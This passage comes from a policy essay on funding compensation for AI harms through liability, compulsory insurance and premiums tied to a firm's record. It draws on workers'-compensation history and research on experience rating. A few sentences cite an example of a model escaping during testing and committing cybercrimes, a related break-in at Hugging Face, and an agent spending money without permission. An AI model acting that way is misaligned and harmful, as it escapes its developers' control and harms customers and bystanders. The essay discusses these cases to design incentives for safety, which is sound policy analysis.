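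Victims make choices about risk too. A business decides how much of its work to hand to an AI agent, and it will hand over more if someone else pays for every mistake. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the entire loss. A fund could come closer than a court, since it can charge the developer for the entire loss and pay the victim only part of it. Partial compensation would hurt bystanders, who usually have no say in how much anyone uses AI.

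Reputation also gives firms a reason to be careful, especially when the victims are their customers. In another of Shavell's examples, diners who know how clean each restaurant is will avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants will keep clean without any threat of liability. If diners know only how clean restaurants are on average, no restaurant can charge more for a cleaner kitchen. AI customers are probably more like the second group of diners, since few can tell which of two models is more likely to fail badly. Reputation does less to protect non-customers such as Hugging Face. It still matters under either system, though a fund may privately settle claims that a trial would have made public.

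### Compulsory cover for firms that cannot pay

The developer in the invented example could pay any court award. Suppose instead that it has only $25 million, and that the precaution cuts the chance of a single $100 million harm by eight percentage points. If a court awarded $120 million, the developer could pay only $25 million of it. Under lawsuits, the precaution would therefore be worth $0.6 million to the developer instead of $2.88 million.

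Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive by charging the firm a premium it can pay now for harm it could not pay for later. Shavell describes someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected loss is $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 in expected losses, but takes $500 off the insured person's premium if the insurer can see the improvement. The premium also discourages people from taking up an activity that does more harm than good, while the threat of losing $100,000 may not be enough to deter them.

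In Shavell's 1986 model, compulsory full insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care, and none if they cannot. Paying the premium can weaken the incentive a little further because it leaves the insured with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for insurance has only $170,000 left.

Experience rating falls between these extremes. Shavell notes that when premiums rise after claims, even a fully insured firm has some reason to be careful. But the increase comes after the harm, when a poor firm can close instead of paying. If the $25 million developer caused the $100 million harm and the victim claimed, the fund would pay out $70 million. At a credibility of 0.9, it would try to recover about $64 million from the developer in higher premiums but could get at most $25 million. The precaution is therefore worth only $1.2 million to the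 developer, twice as much as under lawsuits but far less than its cost.

Risk rating avoids this problem because it adjusts the premium before any harm occurs. An insurer that could verify the precaution would immediately cut the premium by $3.36 million, the full reduction in expected claims, and the developer would buy the precaution. For small firms that could cause large, rare harms, a fund's ability to inspect therefore matters more than its ability to count claims. Such harms also leave little data for calculating Z.

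The main alternative to compulsory insurance is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Firms then have their own money at stake, so the requirement does not weaken their incentive to take care, but it may shut out firms that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily afford the $100,000. Businesses can usually borrow against future profits to pay a premium, so Shavell favors full compulsory cover for harm to strangers when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes. When insurers cannot observe this, an asset requirement may work better.

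There is some evidence that compulsory insurance works in practice. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof problem, and treats one of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes.

### When cover makes firms safer overall

The same fund can make one developer more careful and another less careful. At a credibility of 0.5, the solvent developer saves $2.02 million under the hypothetical fund, down from $2.88 million under uninsured lawsuits. For the developer with $25 million, the fund doubles the saving from $0.6 million to $1.2 million.

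Trout calls the first outcome a "net hazard effect" and the second a "net regulatory effect". Insurance always creates some moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by pricing each firm's risk, making the firm bear part of every loss, inspecting it, or refusing cover unless it follows safety rules. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. Cover has a net regulatory effect when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout stresses that this is possible only if something was already distorting firms' level of care, since an insurer cannot improve on a firm that already takes the right amount.

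For AI, Trout expects the largest gains from insuring rare catastrophes that mostly hurt strangers. Developers already have commercial reasons to fix everyday errors that annoy their customers, but much less reason to prepare for these catastrophes. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The break-in at Hugging Face the following summer was a milder version.

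Trout does not think that a lack of assets is the main problem at the leading developers. Commercial insurers could cover perhaps $20 billion of harm for a single firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, though some startups probably could not have on their 2025 finances. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI or xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

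Trout thinks competition distorts developers' decisions more. A developer that falls behind may lose its investors long before any accident bankrupts it. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which fear of failure can lead firms to take more care or less. Firms that mainly fear ruinous accidents may take more care than is efficient, because their owners would lose future profits as well as present assets. Firms that mainly fear poor profits cut back on care to save money. Developers also have less reason to fund safety research because their competitors share the benefits, and founders may be overconfident.

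A premium may do little about some of these problems. Trout argues that if an insurer only charged each developer accurately for its risk, developers racing for market share would still face the same choice between safety and speed. The insurer, which would have no stake in which developer won, would have to do more, such as setting minimum safety rules for every developer it covered or paying for research that helped them all.

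Trout therefore recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes only, ideally from a mutual or another specialist insurer that covers all the major developers. Such an insurer would keep more of the benefit of its own research. It would also have to identify dangerous developers before accidents happened, because so much would be at risk on each policy. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Insurers sometimes cut their costs by helping clients avoid blame, for instance by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings secret. No-fault liability would make that tactic less useful, because payment would not depend on blame.

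Trout offers a theory of when insurers could make developers safer, but does not estimate how large the effect would be. Trout also acknowledges many cases in which insurers did little. American car insurers jointly fund crash research, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception.

If insurers set safety rules, the share of the harm's cost that a developer bears would matter less. Even a fund with a flat levy could refuse to cover a developer that skipped the $3 million precaution. If the law required developers to have cover, the developer would then weigh the $3 million against losing its right to operate, rather than against a saving of $0.67 million. The fund would have to know that the precaution worked and be willing to turn away one of its largest contributors.

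## Did no-fault compensation make workplaces safer or people less careful?

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states replaced negligence suits over workplace injuries with no-fault compensation. Employers had to pay for many more accidents than before, which gave them more reason to prevent accidents, but workers had less reason to be careful because they could count on some income if they got hurt. Economists have tried to work out which effect was larger. Deaths probably fell in factories, although the evidence is weak, and they appear to have risen in coal mines.

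### How much more employers paid

Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that accident payments rose by 75 to 200 percent relative to wages. The increase was larger in Wisconsin, where employers paid about 25 cents in wage and medical benefits per $100 of payroll in 1906, under negligence law, and 82 cents in 1913, under workers' compensation. Payments by Stonega, the coal company that employed Jim Hurd, rose from 97 cents per $100 to $1.70, although Virginia's law was one of the least generous in the country.

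Accidents had been cheap for employers until then. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* argues that this is why American industry developed its methods with little regard for safety. The switch therefore dropped the question of fault and also made accidents more expensive. A study that compares death rates before and after cannot easily separate the effects of these two changes.

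Earlier employers' liability laws limited employers' defenses and made accidents more expensive for them, but workers still had to prove fault. If these laws affected deaths in the same way as workers' compensation, the added expense probably mattered more than the abolition of fault.

Workers bore at least part of the increase in compensation costs through lower pay. In coal mining, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of benefits a miner could expect, roughly enough to cover the operators' insurance costs.

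These wage cuts complicate the link between compensation and safety. Ehrenberg (1988), in *Workers' Compensation, Wages, and the Risk of Injury*, points out that if workers know the dangers and can easily change jobs, a dangerous employer already pays for its accidents through higher wages. Compensation then replaces part of those wages, and the employer's incentive to prevent accidents stays the same. The incentive can even weaken if premiums do not fully reflect the employer's own accidents, because the employer can now attract workers to dangerous jobs with a smaller wage increase. Compensation makes employers more careful only where wages had not fully reflected the danger.

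### Why the studies count deaths

Reported injuries rose sharply after the switch to workers' compensation, but much of the increase came from fuller reporting. The *Appendixes* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) to the same history show recorded serious nonfatal accidents rising two- to tenfold, while deaths changed much less. Illinois coal mines reported about four injuries for every death between 1897 and 1906. In 1919, several years after the state adopted workers' compensation, they had 145 deaths and 7,652 injuries that qualified for payment, or about 53 for every death.

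Factories and other workplaces in Ohio reported 795 serious accidents in 1910. The number rose to 1,481 in 1911, after the state tightened its reporting rules, and reached 7,344 once workers' compensation was in place. Deaths in the same industries rose from 163 in 1910 to 195 in 1912.

Under negligence law, a worker who expected to collect nothing had little reason to report an injury, and reporting one might give them a reputation as accident-prone or troublesome. Employers also had a reason to keep quiet, since a report could bring a factory inspector. In 1911 Minnesota's labor commissioner wrote to a foundry that had reported nothing for a year and asked, "Can it be possible that no accidents have occurred"? Workers' compensation gave injured workers a reason to report their injuries.

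A death is much harder to hide than an injury, so the main studies of the switch to no-fault compensation use death rates. The choice of measure matters in Stonega's records, where serious and slight accidents per ton of coal both roughly doubled after Virginia's law took effect in 1919, but deaths per ton hardly changed.

### Factories and railroads

In a 1976 paper, the economist James Chelius found that machinery deaths declined under both employers' liability laws and workers' compensation. He compared death rates in 26 states from 1900 to 1940, using death certificates that the Census Bureau had collected under uniform definitions. The certificates did not consistently identify deaths at work, so he counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 percent of which happened in workplaces. He divided these deaths by the size of each state's labor force, compared the result with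 the national rate for the same year, and controlled for state safety regulation.

The weakness of these figures is that they divide deaths by the size of the labor force, which does not measure how many hours people spent near dangerous machines. Working hours and mechanization both changed at different speeds in different states. Fishback and Kantor warn that the resulting error may outweigh any information the figures contain about the risk of death.

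In 1992, Buffum reanalyzed the data with controls for differences between states, including safety inspection, union membership, and the shares of workers in mining and railroading and in large firms. Using Chelius's method, he reproduced Chelius's result. With alternative methods, workers' compensation still appeared to reduce deaths, but the effect was smaller and he could not distinguish it from zero. He also used state agencies' counts of industrial deaths, which rose after the switch to workers' compensation. The agencies' reporting rules differed and may have changed over time, so Fishback and Kantor suspect that much of this rise came from better reporting.

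Both studies could compare states with and without the new system for only a short period, because nearly all states had switched by 1921. Those that had not switched by 1918 were mostly in the South. The comparison depends heavily on about ten years that included a world war.

States also regulated safety directly during this period. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2005) lists 13 kinds of mine safety rule, such as daily checks for gas and minimum visits by foremen. By 1930 the coal states had each adopted between 3 and 10 of them. In manufacturing, states often enforced their safety rules poorly. Chelius controls for regulation, which reduces the risk of crediting workers' compensation with the effects of these rules, but enforcement is hard to measure.

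Buffum found clearer results for railroads. Accident rates fell after a 1906 federal law limited two of the three defenses that interstate railroads could use against injured employees. The law did not create a no-fault system, and interstate railroad workers still have to prove negligence. So if Buffum is right, the railroads became safer because lawsuits became a greater threat.

### Coal mines

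Price Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that miners' death rates were 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. He controlled for mining regulations, the price of coal, the use of cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. Fishback and Kantor calculated that an increase of that size means about one extra death a year for every 690 miners.

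These data are better than Chelius's because federal agencies collected them specifically for coal mines, covering every kind of accident, the number of workers, and the hours and days they worked. Buffum used a slightly different sample and found a 19 percent increase. Better reporting of deaths could still explain part of the rise.

| Study | Employers' liability laws (worker must prove fault) | Workers' compensation (no fault) |
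|---|---|---|
| **Chelius:** machinery deaths, 26 states | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths |
| **Buffum:** same data, more controls | Not reported here | Fewer deaths, but possibly no effect |
| **Buffum:** interstate railroads | Fewer accidents | Does not apply |
| **Fishback:** coal mines, 23 states | 20 percent more deaths | 28 percent more deaths |
| **Buffum:** coal mines, separate sample | 25 percent more deaths | 19 percent more deaths |

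In coal mining, deaths rose by similar amounts whether or not injured miners had to prove fault. In Chelius's data, machinery deaths fell under both fault-based and no-fault laws. Removing the need to prove fault therefore does not explain why deaths rose in mines and fell in factories. Both kinds of law raised what employers paid and what workers could expect to receive, and those payments seem to have had different effects in different workplaces.

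An earlier version of Fishback's coal study, from 1987, separated states by who sold the insurance. Death rates were 23 percent higher where a state fund had a monopoly and 20 percent higher where it competed with private insurers. In states without a fund, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Private insurers may have been better at making mines safe, but the states that set up funds may also have differed in other ways.

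### Machine guards and roof falls

Fishback and Kantor think the difference between factories and mines came from who could prevent accidents cheaply. In a factory, it was usually the employer, who could put guards around blades and gears once and protect everyone who used the machine afterward. A foreman could probably visit 60 workers in two hours, or watch the whole floor from a catwalk.

A coal miner worked in his own "room", often in a remote part of the mine, and a foreman might need a whole day to visit 60 men. The miner decided when to stop loading coal and put up new roof props. He was paid by the ton, so time spent on props cost him money. Under negligence law, he also knew that he would probably get little or nothing if the roof fell because he had not propped it. Workers' compensation paid him even if he was at fault, so he could work faster and take more risks.

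The promise of compensation could lead to more deaths, even though miners who died could not collect it. Only one mining accident in 50 or 100 was fatal, so a miner who delayed propping the roof would have been thinking mainly about bruises and broken bones, but some of the extra roof falls killed people.

Mine operators responded to the higher cost of accidents by setting up first-aid teams and expanding safety training, and insurers charged safer mines lower premiums. But preventing the extra roof falls would have required many more supervisors, and Fishback and Kantor conclude that operators found it cheaper to pay the claims.

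This account fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody measured how often miners set props before and after the switch. Fishback's death rates combine all causes. A better test would check whether roof falls increased more than accidents that individual miners could not control, such as those caused by poor ventilation. At Stonega, where one might expect the same pattern, deaths per ton did not rise.

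Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were not worse off, because they chose to take more risk in return for higher earnings and had better compensation if an accident happened. This argument is more persuasive for a miner who endangered only himself than for one whose haste could bring the roof down on someone else.

### Higher benefits in modern workplaces

By the 1980s every state had a workers' compensation program, so economists could no longer compare such programs directly with negligence law and instead compared more and less generous benefits. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 national household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. They found lower death rates where benefits were higher, and estimated that the rate would rise by more than 20 percent without workers' compensation. The extra care employers took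 to avoid higher premiums seemed to outweigh any carelessness among workers.

This is probably the best-known evidence that a no-fault system can save lives, but it does not show that such a system deters better than lawsuits. Moore and Viscusi extrapolated from differences in benefits to having no benefits at all. If states abolished workers' compensation, injured workers would presumably regain the right to sue, which would give employers a different reason to be careful.

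Most studies of nonfatal injuries suggest the opposite. Chelius (1974), in *The Control of Industrial Accidents*, examined 1967 data on 2,627 factories with more than 100 employees each, in 13 states. Injury rates were higher in states where employers had to cover more of the cost of an injury. He suggested that workers might have become less careful, but also that the same risk might cost employers less than it cost workers, for example because employers could insure it more cheaply.

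Morantz (2016), in *Rejecting the Grand Bargain*, reviews the later research and reports that nearly all of it found more claims, longer claims or higher costs when benefits rose or when workers waited less time for their first payment. This research includes two 1990 papers by Alan Krueger and a 1995 study by Bruce Meyer, Kip Viscusi and David Durbin on time off work. The 1995 study used a natural experiment, meaning a real-world change that affects some people and not others, much as a planned trial would.

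More claims do not necessarily mean more injuries. Ehrenberg separates three ways in which workers might respond to higher benefits:

- **Taking less care.** Workers may take fewer precautions against minor accidents, which causes real injuries.
- **Filing more often.** Someone with a sore back who would have kept working may now file a claim. The number of injuries stays the same.
- **Staying off work longer.** Workers may take more time to recover, which raises the cost of an injury that would have happened anyway.

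Only the first response makes a workplace more dangerous. The second, more claiming, may even be desirable if low benefits had kept people with genuine injuries from claiming. It can also hide the third, longer absences. If higher benefits lead ten injured workers to stay home for 22 days each instead of 20, and lead ten people with minor injuries to claim for four days each, the average claim falls from 20 days to 13, even though nobody has returned to work sooner.

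Employers can respond to higher benefits by spending more on safety, but they can also dispute more claims or press injured workers to return to work earlier. The last two responses reduce what employers pay without preventing any injuries.

The findings on deaths and injuries are compatible. A death costs an employer far more than a sprain, so employers have more reason to prevent deaths. Workers also have strong reasons to avoid being killed or maimed, however generous the benefits, and they can't fake a death to collect them. Benefits may also have become more tempting after many states raised their weekly limits in the 1970s, because the payments were free of income tax and came close to replacing all of a worker's take-home pay. Ruser found that higher benefits increased injuries less at large firms, which fits the idea that the employer's incentive can offset the worker's.

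### Texas employers that opted out

Texas is the only state that lets almost any private employer opt out of workers' compensation. Employees of a firm that opts out can sue it for negligence, and the firm cannot use the three old defenses. In 2012 about a third of Texas firms had opted out, and they employed 19 percent of the state's workers.

Most large firms that opt out set up their own no-fault plans, so their workers can claim benefits and still sue. These plans resemble a fund that pays victims without barring lawsuits. If employers had become careless because workers couldn't sue, accidents should fall when workers can sue again.

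Morantz tested this with records from 15 large companies that operated in many states between 1998 and 2010, comparing each company's Texas sites with its sites elsewhere. For ten of the companies, the study also compared claims before and after they opted out. The total number of claims did not change significantly, but claims for lost wages fell by about a third. Severe injuries with a sudden, obvious cause, such as amputations, fractures and the loss of an eye, fell by about 47 percent. Workers have little reason to invent or conceal such injuries, so the drop could mean that the companies became much safer.

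It could also mean that they rejected more claims. Their plans typically required workers to report an injury within 24 hours or by the end of the shift, and gave the companies many other grounds for refusing to pay. Texas law does not protect these workers from being fired for making a claim. Morantz counted only injuries on which a company had paid something, so a broken arm would be missing from the data if the company refused to pay anything for it.

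*Opting out of Workers' Compensation* (Jinks, Kniesner and colleagues, 2019) provides some support for this second explanation. It covers 25 companies that left the Texas system between 2004 and 2016, using records of 846,376 injuries in Texas and other states. Medical and wage payments fell substantially and people returned to work sooner, but the companies also denied more claims. Litigation did not increase.

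An older study by Richard Butler compared Texas firms inside and outside the workers' compensation system and found no difference in death rates. Firms that had opted out had more nonfatal claims, perhaps because their plans usually paid lost wages from the first day, while workers' compensation had a seven-day waiting period. But the two groups differed in size, pay and workforce, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of opting out. Morantz's comparison within each company is more convincing evidence of that effect, although the companies still chose whether and when to leave.

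The threat of lawsuits was also weaker than it might appear. *Opting Out of Workers' Compensation in Texas* (Morantz, 2010) surveyed large companies that had opted out and found that about 85 percent of their plans sent disputes to compulsory arbitration. Most companies reported little or no trouble with litigation, though some had paid claims of more than $500,000. In the 2016 study, legal costs made up a trivial share of accident costs. But that study measured costs mainly one year after each injury, when many lawsuits would still be unresolved. Companies may also take precautions against a rare large verdict even if they never have to pay one.

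Lawsuits may make employers safer even when a no-fault plan is in place, but the Texas evidence does not prove it, because no one has shown how many of the missing severe injuries never happened.

### Who can prevent harm from AI?

Nobody has tested these effects on AI developers, so any lesson for them is an inference from factories and mines. The most useful lesson is probably that a charge works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Chelius made this argument about employers and workers. He expected that employers could prevent accidents more cheaply where one safety measure could protect many people, and that workers could do so where carelessness caused most accidents.

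Some AI harms resemble factory accidents. If an agent tends to spend money without permission, its developer can make it ask for confirmation, which fixes the problem for every user at once. Only the developer can secure the computers on which it tests an unreleased model. Charging developers for these harms should improve safety if the amount they pay depends on how much harm they cause.

Other harms depend more on the deployer. A hospital decides whether a doctor reviews an AI system's advice, and a business decides whether an agent can delete its records or only read them. The developer may be no better able to supervise these choices than a mine foreman with 60 rooms to visit is to supervise his miners. If a fund charges only developers, deployers may supervise their AI systems less.

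Suppose an agent at one business causes $100,000 of expected harm a year. The developer could prevent it by redesigning the agent for $150,000 a year, or the business could prevent it by paying someone $20,000 to check the agent's work. A fund that charges only the developer would lead neither to act. The developer would rather pay $100,000 than $150,000, as the mine operators preferred to pay claims, and the business would save nothing by checking. If the business had to bear 30 percent of the harm, it would spend $20,000 to save $30,000.

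The developer could also pay the business to be careful, for example by giving it a discount for reviewing its agents' work. In Chelius's theory, such bargains would lead to the right precautions regardless of who was liable, provided that negotiating and enforcing them cost nothing. Mine operators could in principle have paid miners to set props, but they would have had to check that the miners did so.

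AI developers may find it easier to check how customers use a model when it runs on the developer's own servers. Automated monitoring could then supervise customers as a foreman supervises workers, though customers might object on privacy grounds. Such monitoring is impossible for downloaded models, so charging the developer would do little to make users of those models more careful.

Two differences between AI and workplaces limit the comparison. If Fishback and Kantor are right, some miners became less careful even though they were often risking their own lives. A deployer often puts other people at risk, so it has less reason to be careful once a fund has taken over its liability. Bystanders can do little to avoid harm from a system they may not know exists, so compensating them is unlikely to make them careless. Moral hazard is therefore mainly a concern among deployers and users.

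Dangerous employers may also have already paid for some of their risk through higher wages, as Ehrenberg observed, whereas AI developers make no such payment to bystanders. A charge for harm to bystanders would therefore add to a developer's safety incentive without reducing any existing payment, and its effect could be larger than the workplace studies suggest.

To charge whoever controlled the risk, a fund would have to decide who that was. Investigating every claim would bring back much of the expense of a negligence suit. The fund could instead set shares in advance for broad types of harm. For example, it could charge developers for security failures during testing and split the cost of agents' mistakes between developers and deployers. Those shares would sometimes be wrong, and would need to change as prevention became cheaper. Manufacturers discovered how many accidents they could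 prevent with simple machine guards, and developers may find similarly cheap ways to prevent harms that only their customers can prevent today.

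## Do premiums tied to a firm's own record make it invest in safety?

Employers usually report somewhat fewer workers' compensation claims once their premiums depend on their own claims records. The drop is roughly 3 to 10 percent in the more careful estimates. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from safer workplaces. Few studies have examined what employers do in response, and some of those found that employers disputed claims as well as preventing injuries.

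### How one injury changes later premiums

Each class of employers, such as roofers or banks, has a premium rate per $100 of payroll. A firm with a $2 million payroll and a class rate of $5 would owe $100,000 a year. Experience rating multiplies this premium by a modifier, which is above 1 if the firm's claims have been worse than expected.

The class rate alone can make an economy safer. As Thomason explains in *Workplace Injuries and Diseases* (2005), dangerous industries pay higher rates and so charge higher prices, which moves customers and jobs toward safer industries. But a firm's incentive to prevent its own accidents comes almost entirely from its modifier.

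The modifier responds slowly to claims. In California, the modifier for 2026 depends on claims from policy years 2022 through 2024. If a worker fell off a ladder in 2024, the employer's premium would not change in 2025, but it would be higher from 2026 through 2028. The claim would drop out of the calculation in 2029. On the same schedule, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model that caused a harm before its premium went up. The prospect of the increase could still affect how the developer built its next model.

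The table shows the effect of a $60,000 claim on three hypothetical firms. Before that claim, each firm's claims had exactly matched what its insurer expected. For simplicity, the premium covers only expected claims. The modifier is 1 plus the firm's credibility multiplied by the ratio of unexpected claims to three years' expected claims.

| | Small firm | Medium firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
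| **Annual premium before the claim** | $10,000 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| **Credibility** | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **New modifier** | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.009 |
| **Extra premium over three years** | $3,000 | $18,000 | $54,000 |
| **Share of the claim the firm repays** | 5% | 30% | 90% |

The small firm's premium rises by the largest percentage, but the increase repays the smallest share of the claim. Its owner may well be annoyed by a 10 percent rise, but avoiding it would not save enough to justify spending much on prevention.

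Actual premium formulas usually give the most weight to the first few thousand dollars of each claim, because frequent small accidents predict future losses better than one big accident does. A minor injury can therefore raise a firm's premiums by more than the amount of the claim. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012), which reports preliminary results, gives the example of a California employer just large enough for experience rating, which pays a total of $12,000 more in premiums over three years after a single $3,700 claim.

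Neuhauser and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 claim raised the premium of a small rated employer by about 16 percent, but that of an unrated employer just below the size threshold by only 0.5 percent. Insurers could have charged unrated employers more in other ways, such as moving them to a more expensive company in the same group, but they rarely did. In another chapter of *Workplace Injuries and Diseases*, Karen Roberts argues that insurers set prices to cover expected claims, not to change employers' behavior. If a law only required AI developers to buy insurance, their premiums might therefore hardly depend on their records.

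### What happened to claims

American researchers at first had no direct measure of how strongly insurers adjusted each firm's premium, so they used the firm's size as a proxy, as Ruser did in his study of manufacturing industries. His later paper, *Workers' Compensation and Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Ruser, 1991), uses data on individual factories from 1979 to 1984 and reports that higher benefits increased lost-workday injuries less at larger factories. The industry data had shown this pattern less clearly.

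Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, though. They can spread the cost of a safety department over more workers, for instance, and may find it easier to respond when injuries become more expensive. A better test is to change the premiums and see whether claims change.

The Canadian province of British Columbia provided such a test in 1986, when its Workers' Compensation Board, the province's only insurer for work injuries, extended experience rating from a few industries to almost all of them. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) studied 4,293 newly rated firms from 1983 to 1992. Under the new formula, a firm whose claims cost 20 percent less than its industry's average, relative to payroll, paid 20 percent less than the industry's base rate. The board limited the adjustment to a third in either direction, so a firm with a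 base rate of $3 per $100 of payroll could pay between $2 and $4. The limit protected small firms from ruinous increases, but a firm with triple the average claim costs saved nothing on premiums by cutting them to double.

Total claims fell by 8.1 percent in data grouped by industry and by 21.4 percent in data on individual firms. Campolieti and colleagues put more trust in the smaller figure because they had to estimate each firm's workforce from average wages in its industry, which makes the firm-level results look more precise than they are. The two sets of data agree on the direction of the change for each type of claim:

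| Type of claim | Claims per 1,000 workers a year | Average cost (Canadian dollars) | Change, industry data | Change, firm data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical care only** | 60.5 | $83 | −8.3% | −24.4% |
| **Short-term disability** | 64.4 | $1,807 | −8.5% | −20.0% |
| **Long-term disability** | 1.3 | $30,071 | +33.3% | +23.9% |

Deaths were too rare to show a clear effect. The increase in long-term disability claims matters because those claims are expensive. At the average costs in the table, the industry data imply that employers saved about $10,000 a year per 1,000 workers on less serious claims but paid about $13,000 more for long-term claims. The firm data imply savings of about $24,000 and extra costs of about $9,000. It is therefore unclear whether injuries cost less overall.

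Campolieti and colleagues suspect that the formula itself distorted the claims. The board counted only costs that arose within about 30 months, and it assessed less than half of long-term disability costs in the first three years after an injury. An employer could therefore keep an expensive pension off its record by disputing it long enough. A similar cutoff in an AI fund would give developers little reason to prevent harms that take years to surface, such as debt that customers slowly build up because of a lending model.

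The study also lacks a good comparison group. More than 90 percent of the firms entered the program in the same year, 1987, so anything else that changed in British Columbia's workplaces around then could have affected the results. The raw claim rate fell when the program began, climbed back to its old level and fell again only after three years.

Evidence from Ontario, another Canadian province, covers more firms but has the same difficulty. In 2004 the province made premiums considerably more sensitive to every firm's record. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) covers 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Total claims fell after the change, as did claims for lost time, permanent impairments and sudden injuries, but these declines were in line with longer trends. Some kinds of claim also responded in some periods and not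 in others, so Tompa and colleagues thought firms might be concentrating on managing claims and costs.

Ontario charged each firm its industry's average rate and then sent it a rebate or a surcharge at the end of the year. British Columbia adjusted the rate in advance and more gradually. Tompa's team later compared the two using data on 13,000 firms in Ontario and 6,600 in British Columbia over five years. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C.* (2016), claims fell further and faster in Ontario, but the effect lasted longer in British Columbia.

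Tompa sees a trade-off in how quickly premiums respond to a firm's record. A large rebate this year may tempt a firm to fight claims aggressively for a few months. If the firm must wait years for a lower premium, it has less to gain from doing that, but it may also decide that an expensive safety improvement will take too long to pay for itself. Many AI startups plan only as far as their next funding round, so a discount several years away might mean little to them.

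The most detailed recent study is *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its authors work for the Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California. The bureau, whose members are insurers, calculates the state's modifiers, so it was evaluating a system that it runs.

In the best-known result from Zhang and colleagues, claims at employers that had just become large enough for experience rating fell 17 percent more in the first year than claims at similar employers just below the threshold. The difference was not statistically significant. The full report mentions this, but the bureau's announcement, WCIRB (2023), does not, and it lists the figure first among its highlights. The data covered 5,309 newly rated employers and 2,644 unrated ones, but most had no claims in the four years studied. Claims for lost time fell 36 percent more among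 the newly rated employers, but that difference was not significant either.

Neuhauser and colleagues had studied the same question with far more data, about 380,000 records in each comparison. Their preliminary estimate was that experience rating would cut injuries and costs among small employers by 8 to 16 percent. The research institute RAND later reported that losses fell by 6 to 9 percent, according to the trade news site WorkCompCentral. That range is more believable than the bureau's 17 percent.

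The bureau's second test was stronger. It compared 14,757 cases in which an employer's modifier rose from below 1 to above 1 with 226,177 cases in which it did not. Modifiers in the first group rose by an average of 34 percentage points. Such a jump usually follows an especially bad year, and the employer's next year will probably be better whatever its insurer does, because of regression to the mean.

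Employers whose modifiers jumped had 200 claims per $100 million of payroll in the bad year that caused the increase. They had 121 the following year, before the new modifier took effect, and 114 in the first year of the higher premium. Most of the 43 percent drop from 200 to 114 happened before the premium rose, so comparing only those two years would overstate the premium's effect.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by starting from the 121. They then subtracted the decline among other rated employers and adjusted for size and industry. Claims fell 3 percent more after a modifier jumped, and the difference grew to 8 percent by the third year. By then, lost-time claims had fallen 11 percent more. These results are statistically significant, and the difference grew gradually, as one would expect if employers needed time to make their workplaces safer.

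Even so, the higher premium may not have caused all of the decline, because the accidents could have alarmed managers. Thomason cites research on safety inspections in which an unexpected rise in accidents one year tended to lead to a fall the next, perhaps because busy managers deal with safety only when it becomes urgent. The bureau also did not study employers whose modifiers fell. If some of them took less care once their premiums went down, the overall benefit of experience rating would be smaller than 8 percent.

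Construction firms responded most, with 15 percent fewer claims by the third year relative to other builders. Their premiums may not be the main reason. Some customers refuse bids from any contractor whose modifier is above a certain level, so a bad record can cost a builder far more in lost work than in insurance. Customers of AI developers could use modifiers in the same way. Gillam (1992), in *Workers Compensation Experience Rating*, objects to screening contractors this way because a high modifier often means that a firm does not fit its class, even though its safety habits are good. This problem would often arise with AI developers, since there are few of them and their products differ so much.

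### Why reviewers disagree

Early reviewers were skeptical. The economist Leslie Boden wrote in 1995 that the research did not show that premiums "provide effective incentives to reduce workplace hazards" (quoted by Campolieti and colleagues). But a 2007 review led by Tompa found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries.

A later and much broader review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), did not confirm this. It covered 100 studies of measures ranging from safety training to new laws, and its results generally matched those of earlier reviews except on economic incentives. Its search ended in July 2015, so it missed the California study and the comparison of the two Canadian provinces. Only about a third of the studies it included were of high quality.

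They found the best results for engineering controls, meaning physical changes that remove a hazard or keep people away from it, especially when these work without anyone having to decide to use them. Training and coaching did much less on their own. A premium's effect on safety therefore depends on how the employer responds, since it can encourage running a poster campaign or hiring a tougher lawyer just as easily as installing a machine guard.

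### What employers do to lower their premiums

Thomason and Pozzebon (2002), in *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*, looked at the choices of about 450 firms in Quebec in 1995. Firms with experience-rated premiums were more likely than others to take measures against injury and disease, even after allowing for their size and the danger of their work. They were also more likely to manage claims aggressively. Claims appear to have fallen as a result of the two efforts together, so the fall cannot tell an insurer which of them worked. (Some of it may be concealment, a subject that needs its own treatment.)

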